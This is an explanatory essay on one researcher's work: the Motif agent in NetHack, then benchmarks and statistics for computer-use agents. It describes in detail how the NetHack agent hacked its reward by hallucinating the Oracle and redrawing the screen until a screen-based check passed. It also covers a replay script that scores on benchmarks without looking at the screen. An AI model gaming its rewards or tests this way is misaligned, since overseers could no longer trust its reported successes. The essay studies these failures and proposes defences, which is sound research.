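The hardest task in the set was to find the Oracle, a character who lives between the fifth and ninth levels. The agent receives a reward of 50 when it stands next to her and nothing before that. No one had reported meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. Trained on the sum of the two rewards, Motif succeeded about 30% of the time.

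The team watched the successful games to find out how the agent had succeeded. The agent almost never left the first level. According to D'Oro's Alignment Forum post *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, it ran in circles there, surviving for thousands of steps, until a yellow mold appeared, a monster whose flesh is hallucinogenic. The agent killed it and ate the corpse at once. In NetHack, a hallucinating player sees every monster as some other, randomly chosen creature that keeps changing. The agent then found a monster and waited, without attacking it, until it looked like the Oracle. The software that runs the task checks whether the Oracle's symbol is on the screen next to the agent's, so it recorded a success.

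A NetHack player objected in the comments that this shouldn't work. The player calculated that, with about 385 types of monster in the game, the agent would need to spend about 137 turns beside a monster to have a 30% chance of seeing the Oracle, and a beginner's character would rarely survive that long. One of the two lead authors investigated and agreed that the agent couldn't have survived this way. The agent had instead found that pressing Enter changes the hallucination without any game time passing, so the monster cannot attack between presses. If each press has one chance in 385, then 137 presses give the 30% that the commenter calculated, and a thousand give about 93%. The exploit therefore relied on both the drug and a way to redraw the screen without using a turn, and neither the paper nor the original post had described the redraw.

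Another reader asked whether the language model had suggested the trick. A commenter who had talked to the author replied that it hadn't, and that the agent had found it by trial and error through RL. The intrinsic reward may still have helped more directly than the commenter implied. The messages with the highest intrinsic reward included several about killing monsters and two prompts about whether to eat a corpse. An agent that often kills things and eats them will eventually eat a yellow mold. The task reward would then have become the main incentive, since by the weights listed in the paper, one success counted as much as 5,000 new messages worth 1 each.

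Klissarov and colleagues call the general phenomenon "misalignment by composition", in which an agent behaves acceptably when it optimizes either of two rewards alone but badly when it optimizes both together.

| Rewards | Variation | Behaviour on the Oracle task |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | none | Learns nothing useful |
| Intrinsic only | none | Plays carefully, does not find the Oracle |
| Both | default prompt | Hallucinates the Oracle, about 30% success |
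| Both | reworded prompt | Goes down the dungeon to look for her |
| Both | success does not count while hallucinating | Succeeds, but less often |

The new prompt in the fourth row asked for the same thing in slightly different words. For example, it called the messages "messages" instead of "descriptions" and asked Llama 2 to comment on its uncertainty. The choice of prompt made no significant difference on the ordinary score task. On the Oracle task, only one of the prompts led to cheating, and nobody could have told which from reading them. D'Oro concludes that engineers may find it very hard to predict whether such a system will behave as intended. The comparison covers a single pair of prompts, so it shows that wording can affect the outcome but not how often it does.

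The last row shows that the agent could sometimes do the real task, and had cheated because cheating was easier. In an earlier result with the default prompt, the largest Llama 2 led agents to "find" the Oracle much more consistently than the smaller versions did. Since that prompt is the one that led to hallucination, much of this apparent gain in skill was probably an increase in cheating.

I have some doubts about the word "composition". The task reward was faulty from the start, and it looked harmless on its own only because the agent trained on it was too weak to find the fault. D'Oro largely concedes this when he calls one of the two separate agents incompetent and the other competent, and attributes the result to the extra abilities that the intrinsic reward provided. A stronger agent trained on the task reward alone might have found the same trick, which would mean that competence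 from any source can expose flaws in a reward.

D'Oro next worries about a different case. He points out that developers often train chat models on several rewards at once, which may conflict, and suspects that some combinations could produce bad behaviour that no single reward would. This is plausible, but the trouble there would come from conflict between the rewards. The NetHack rewards did not conflict in that way, since one taught the agent skills and the other had a loophole it could exploit.

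### Wireheading or a faulty check

D'Oro calls the behaviour wireheading, a term that comes from experiments in which animals stimulated the reward centres of their own brains. In RL it usually means that an agent interferes with the signal that determines its reward instead of doing what the reward was supposed to measure. A sceptic could argue that the term doesn't fit here, because the agent did not alter the reward or the program that computed it. It made legal moves and received credit because of a badly written check. If the check had used the Oracle's true position in the game's memory instead of the symbol on the screen, eating the mold would not have earned the agent any credit.

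Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, list wireheading, delusion boxes and misspecified reward functions as separate sources of misalignment. A delusion box lets an agent control its own observations, so that it sees whatever would earn a reward. The yellow mold is a fairly literal delusion box. The check was also misspecified, because whoever wrote it had not thought of hallucination. Both descriptions fit, since the faulty check made the reward depend on appearances and the agent then changed the appearances. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues had already formalized this situation in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, where an agent prefers a state in which a sensory error yields the maximum reward although the true reward is small.

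So "wireheading" is defensible if it covers tampering with perception, but misleading if readers take it to mean that the agent wanted reward for its own sake. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which is about algorithms such as PPO, reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. The Motif agent never faced that choice. During training, hallucinating earned a large reward, and PPO made the actions that led to it more likely. Learning more would require letting a trained agent reach the real Oracle when only the hallucinated one gave reward, and observing where it went.

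The NetHack case shows, in unusual detail, that this kind of failure can happen without anyone arranging it. It is weak evidence of how common such failures are, because few environments have a drug that scrambles the player's view, and fewer have a key that redraws the view without penalty. The team had also changed how the game handles eating, because the original software did not let the agent eat most of the items it carried, and they did not test whether the trick depended on that change. They discovered the failure by watching the games, since the success rate alone looked like a breakthrough on an unsolved task. That method probably carries over to other environments.

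### Later work and D'Oro's views on reward

Motif fixes its reward before the agent starts to learn, and that reward is limited by Llama 2's knowledge of the game. The interviewer on TalkRL suggested that the method relies on a kind of optimism, since a hidden door in NetHack usually has something good behind it. D'Oro answered that terrible things can be behind doors too, that expert players know this, and that the language model's limited knowledge was a drawback. He proposed fine-tuning the model on text about the new task, much as a person reads the rules before playing. He also expected models that can process images to remove the need for written messages.

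Later papers took the research in several directions. MaestroMotif, which Klissarov, D'Oro and much of the same team presented as an oral paper at ICLR 2025, is also set in NetHack. It uses language-model feedback to create a separate reward for each of several skills, and a language model writes the code that decides when to use each skill. ONI, from a group at Meta that included Henaff and Zhang, collects the language model's judgements while the agent is playing, so it doesn't need a dataset gathered in advance. Klissarov also revisited the choice that he and D'Oro had made after a few days of brainstorming. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, which he wrote with Hjelm and colleagues, evaluates language models across a range of environments, both as direct choosers of actions and in indirect roles.

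D'Oro's interest moved towards the reliability of the signals that agents learn from. According to his AI Engineer biography, he argues that rewards cannot always be fully trusted and that learning under those conditions should be central to RL research. What he wrote and said himself in 2023 is narrower. In the Alignment Forum post, he expects misalignment by composition to become more likely as agents grow more powerful and act in open-ended settings. He mentions "rough ideas" for simple fixes in NetHack, thinks the general problem may need stronger fixes, and asks readers for suggestions. On the podcast, he called for a "science of AI agents" that would study systems built on language models with the rigour that RL researchers had developed for decision-making. At Meta, he later applied some of that rigour to benchmarks, which can also give agents credit for tasks they haven't really done.

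## Testing computer-use agents at Meta and founding Programma Labs

D'Oro first studied agents made of little more than a language model in a game much simpler than NetHack. In *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024) prompted Mixtral, an open language model, to choose repeatedly between two buttons with random payoffs. Even when both buttons paid the same on average, the model usually settled on one after a few presses. Making its text more random barely changed this. The group got it to explore more by adding a vector to its internal activations. They had computed the vector from earlier games, giving more weight to moments when the model was uncertain about its choice. Much stronger models have since replaced Mixtral, so the finding is now mainly of historical interest.

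At Meta, D'Oro moved on to computer-use agents, AI systems that operate software through its screen by tapping, clicking and typing. *ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025) lists six things users need from such an agent: actuation (doing the task), disambiguation, evaluation, personalization, transparency and safety. The framework divides each of these into tiers of increasing difficulty, so that designers and engineers can discuss an agent's progress in the same terms. The group offers it as a guide for designing benchmarks and doesn't specify how to build the agent.

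### Training agents to use a phone

Developers often train these agents on recordings of people completing tasks. *DigiData* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced 152,000 such recordings, covering 8,275 goals in 26 Android apps. D'Oro was one of seven core contributors. Annotators explored each app's screens and menus exhaustively, then wrote goals to cover its features. The goals took people 9.2 steps on average, compared with 6.5 and 5.5 in the two earlier large datasets. A language model checked each recording, people reviewed the ones it rejected, and the group discarded the 5.3% that failed both checks.

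The accompanying benchmark, DigiData-Bench, has 309 goals in real apps. A person prepares the phone, watches the agent, stops any unsafe action and judges the result. The group's best agent, which had eight billion parameters and wrote out its reasoning before acting, succeeded 47.3% of the time. GPT-4o, without special training, succeeded 27.8% of the time, and human experts 90.1%. In kinds of apps that the training data didn't include, the best agent's success rate fell to 36.7%, and more data of the same sort didn't significantly improve it.

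Many researchers had been using step accuracy, which is easier to measure. They showed the agent one screenshot at a time from a human recording and counted how often it chose the same action as the person. But an agent can also succeed by taking a different route or recovering from a wrong tap. An agent that matched people on 70.7% of steps would complete a nine-step task only about 4% of the time if every step had to match. One of the group's agents had that step accuracy but succeeded 44.3% of the time. When used to rank agents, step accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.72 with human judgement, compared with 0.94 for GPT-4o judging whole attempts.

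### A script that never looks at the screen

Judging whole attempts doesn't help if an agent can succeed without understanding the task. Many automated benchmarks restore the same starting state before every attempt. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues exploited this with a "replay agent". They let a frontier model attempt each task, saved the actions from one successful attempt, and repeated those actions exactly when the task came up again. The replay agent never looks at the screen, and its whole script takes up about a megabyte. D'Oro's co-authors were Sneha Silwal, William Wong, Yuxuan Sun, Fanyi Xiao, Manchen Wang, Eric Gan, Allen Bolourchi and Joseph Tighe. All but Xiao had also worked on DigiData.

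The group tried the script on OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop computers; MobileWorld, which tests them on phones; and its own benchmark, DigiWorld. The source model was Gemini 3 Pro for MobileWorld and Claude Opus 4.6 for the other two.

| Benchmark | Source model | Replay agent |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | 45.7% | 6.9% |

The replay agent's success on the first two benchmarks follows from simple probability. Suppose the source model succeeds at a task with probability *p* and makes *k* independent attempts. It fails every time with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of obtaining at least one successful recording is

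1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, a sequence of actions that worked once will work again, so the formula also gives the replay agent's chance of success. The same formula defines pass@k, a common metric for the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Averaged over all the tasks in a benchmark, the replay agent's expected score therefore equals the source model's pass@k.

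If the source model succeeds half the time, the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, so the replay agent would succeed 87.5% of the time. Even if the model succeeded only once in a hundred attempts, 459 attempts would be enough for the replay agent to reach a 99% success rate.

The gain comes entirely from tasks on which the model is inconsistent. A model that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest also averages 50%, but its replay agent can't do better. The paper doesn't report how many attempts the group recorded per task, so the small gap on OSWorld could mean they recorded few or Claude was fairly consistent.

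That gap is half a percentage point, or about two of OSWorld's 369 tasks, and the group reports no confidence intervals, though it criticizes other researchers for leaving them out. The gap on MobileWorld is larger, but the group ran only 96 of its 201 tasks, omitting the rest because of missing credentials, unstable services or a broken app. These weaknesses matter less because the argument requires only that the script score about as well as the model, since a script that ignores the screen should fail almost every task.

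The result doesn't show that Claude or Gemini had memorized anything. The recordings came from models that looked at the screen and worked out what to do, and their own scores may well reflect that skill. But a developer could train a model on successful recordings of the same tasks, perhaps by accident, and get a high score that meant little. D'Oro and colleagues go further, writing that pass@k on a static benchmark measures memorization capacity instead of capability. That is too strong, because the source model had to solve each task at least once. They also say that these benchmarks contain carefully designed tasks that test real abilities.

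Their practical objection to pass@k is more convincing. Researchers introduced the metric for code generation, where a programmer can generate ten programs, test each one and keep one that works. But a computer-use agent's attempts can have lasting consequences. If it pays the wrong person on its first attempt, a successful second attempt won't recover the money.

Other researchers found similar problems. According to D'Oro and colleagues, Hao Wang's team showed in April 2026 that an agent could get nearly perfect scores on major benchmarks without solving any tasks, and Adam Stein's team found that such exploitation was already widespread.

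### Varying a test without breaking it

Changing the starting state between attempts is the obvious remedy, but careless changes can make a task impossible. D'Oro and colleagues propose five principles for building environments, abbreviated as PRISM.

| Principle | Requirement | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged verification | The checker reads the software's internal state | Appearances can fool a judge that sees only the screen |
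| Realistic environments | Apps look and behave like real ones | Success in toy apps may not carry over |
| Integrity-checked configurations | Every version of a task is possible, consistent and not already complete | Invalid tasks distort the score |
| Sandboxed execution | The environment needs no outside services and resets exactly | Live websites change, so nobody can repeat the test |
| Multifactorial variability | Data, appearance and starting screen vary independently | Agents can succeed with memorized actions |

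The first principle would have ruled out the hallucinated Oracle in NetHack, for example.

The group rated ten existing benchmarks, and none met all five requirements. DigiData-Bench, which several of the group's members had published six months earlier, met only one, realism. The group wrote the criteria itself, and at least one rating looks generous. It gave MobileWorld full marks for sandboxing, even though 40 of the tasks it excluded needed outside cloud services and some of those it ran needed live internet access.

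They built DigiWorld to meet all five requirements. It has 15 Android apps, including ones for email, banking, shopping and booking flights, and 387 task templates, which the paper calls scenarios. One scenario is to send a certain amount of money to a certain person. Filling in the details produces more than 4,300 specific tasks. Each app also has about ten sets of data, ten visual themes and ten starting screens. These combine into about 4.3 million possible configurations, of which more than 3.2 million passed the paper's checks, by its own count.

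These checks run before any agent takes the test. If the task is to send $50 to Alice, the software first fits the task's extra data to the selected account, so that any names and records in the data exist there. It then confirms that the task is possible, which rules out an account with only $30 in it. Finally, it runs the success check on the starting state and rejects the configuration if the check passes, since that would mean Alice's payment is already there. After the agent finishes, the same check compares the app's database with its original contents. In 150 of the 387 scenarios, the agent has to find information, and the software compares the agent's answer with the database.

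On DigiWorld the replay agent succeeded mainly at simple navigation, such as logging out, where the button is always in the same place. This shows that repeating the same actions tends to fail when the screen varies. A slightly more complex script that searched the screen for a button's label might do considerably better, but the experiment didn't include one.

DigiWorld can also show how much a model's success depends on irrelevant details. Claude's success rate on otherwise identical tasks shifted by an average of 16 percentage points when only the visual theme changed, and by 14 when only the starting screen changed. In a conference talk transcribed in AI Engineer's *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), D'Oro said that frontier models are "pretty bad" at coping with such changes in the worst case.

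The averages probably exaggerate the problem because they leave out the direction of each shift. Results vary by chance between repeated attempts, so the averages would be above zero even for an agent that the theme didn't affect. According to an estimate in an appendix to the paper, chance explains nearly all the variation between configurations of the same scenario, leaving a standard deviation of only about five points.

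### Measuring uncertainty

The paper's title refers to a 2021 paper by Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues, who showed that researchers often ranked deep RL algorithms on too little evidence. Three of Agarwal's co-authors, Schwarzer, Courville and Bellemare, also worked with D'Oro at Mila. D'Oro and colleagues argue that the problem is worse in tests of computer-use agents.

Researchers often try each task only three times. If the agent fails all three, the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval, known as the Wald interval, runs from 0% to 0%. That implies certainty that the agent can never succeed, although an agent that succeeds half the time will fail three times in a row once in every eight sets of attempts. The paper recommends the Wilson interval instead. With an observed success rate p̂ from R attempts, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its centre and half-width are

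centre = (p̂ + z²/2R) / (1 + z²/R)

half-width = z/(1 + z²/R) · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/R + z²/4R² )

For no successes in three attempts, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 56%. In simulations based on DigiWorld results with three attempts per configuration, Wald intervals contained the true success rate 25% of the time and Wilson intervals about 95% of the time, a percentage known as coverage.

The score for a whole benchmark also depends on which tasks it includes. If an agent always succeeds on four of an app's eight scenarios and always fails on the other four, it scores 50% every time. Repeating the attempts doesn't show how much the score would change with eight other scenarios from the same app, where the agent might succeed on only three or as many as six.

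To allow for this, the group uses a hierarchical bootstrap. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new datasets at random from the results, with repetition, and recalculating the score for each. The hierarchical version draws at several levels in turn: first scenarios within each app, then configurations within each scenario, then attempts. It averages the results within each app and then across the apps. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. The group tested this on simulated benchmarks whose true scores they knew:

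| Levels drawn at random | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|
| Attempts only | 17% |
| Attempts and configurations | 56% |
| Attempts, configurations and scenarios | 95% |

The 17% figure, which D'Oro also used in his talk, depends on how much the scenarios differ in difficulty. The group based that simulation on the DigiWorld data, where the differences are large. In another simulation, drawing attempts alone gave 60% coverage with milder differences and 86% with none. The full method covered the true score every time in both cases, so its intervals were wider than necessary. The method also treats the 15 apps as fixed, so its intervals don't indicate how well an agent would do in other apps.

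By this standard, the DigiData paper had too little evidence to conclude that measurement error was low. It reported a standard deviation of 0.4 points across three evaluations of one agent, but these repeated the same 309 goals and so captured only the first kind of variation in the table.

On DigiWorld, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar scores with overlapping intervals, while GPT-5.4 was clearly behind. D'Oro and colleagues conclude that the difference between Claude and Gemini isn't statistically meaningful. This may be too cautious. Both models faced the same scenarios, so comparing their results scenario by scenario would cancel out much of the variation in difficulty and might reveal a difference despite the overlapping intervals.

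The group ran these models in April 2026, and agents have improved quickly since then. *CUA-Speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, September 2026), a benchmark, reports scores of up to 91.6% on a representative set of 50 OSWorld tasks. DigiWorld's 45.7% is therefore a poor guide to current agents, and it was never much of a guide to desktop or web use because DigiWorld covers only Android. The argument about replay doesn't depend on which model supplies the recordings.

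Aggarwal and colleagues also describe a "reproducibility crisis" in the field, but they mean a different problem. Researchers run the same benchmark on different machines with different settings, and several widely used tools passed on keystrokes and clicks incorrectly. Their solution is to make the conditions uniform, which is sensible for comparing agents' speed. However, each task still has a specified starting state, which a replay agent could exploit. They ran one agent five times on the 50 tasks, scored it at 90.8% with a spread of 1.8 points, and called the result stable. Like the DigiData check, this doesn't measure how much the score depends on the choice of tasks.

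### Programma Labs

D'Oro still used a Meta email address on the May 2026 paper. When he presented the work at the AI Engineer World's Fair later that year, he said he had just started Programma Labs, which puts its founding around the middle of 2026. He used a hypothetical example to show the cost of false confidence and to argue that a company should sometimes spend more on testing before it chooses a model. If a company runs a million tasks a month and picks a model that is four percentage points worse, it gets 40,000 extra errors a month, which cost $480,000 at $12 each.

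On his last slide, D'Oro invited people to apply for jobs and described Programma's product as infrastructure for "CUA-enabled verification", in which computer-use agents check software by using it. According to AI Engineer's profile *Programma Labs*, checked on August 28, 2026, the company builds software-verification agents and aims to make AI-generated software verifiable by both humans and machines. The profile lists no released product, investors or staff besides D'Oro.

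The Meta group used DigiWorld to test agents on working apps, so its results don't show that Programma's approach of using agents to test apps works. Programma's agent has to distinguish a fault in the software from its own mistake. If 50 of an app's 1,000 features were broken, and the agent failed on all of those and on 54% of the working ones, the rate at which Claude failed DigiWorld's tasks, it would raise 563 alarms, 513 of them false. An agent that failed on only 9% of the working features, roughly the failure rate of the best agents on OSWorld by September, would still raise about 86 false alarms. Repeating the failed checks would remove many of these if the agent's mistakes were random, but not if it made the same mistake each time.

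Other researchers are trying to verify software without using it. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had formally proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such a proof can cover every possible input, but only for a precisely stated property. An agent that uses an app can check only the paths it tries, but along the way it might notice a button that does nothing or a payment page that makes no sense.
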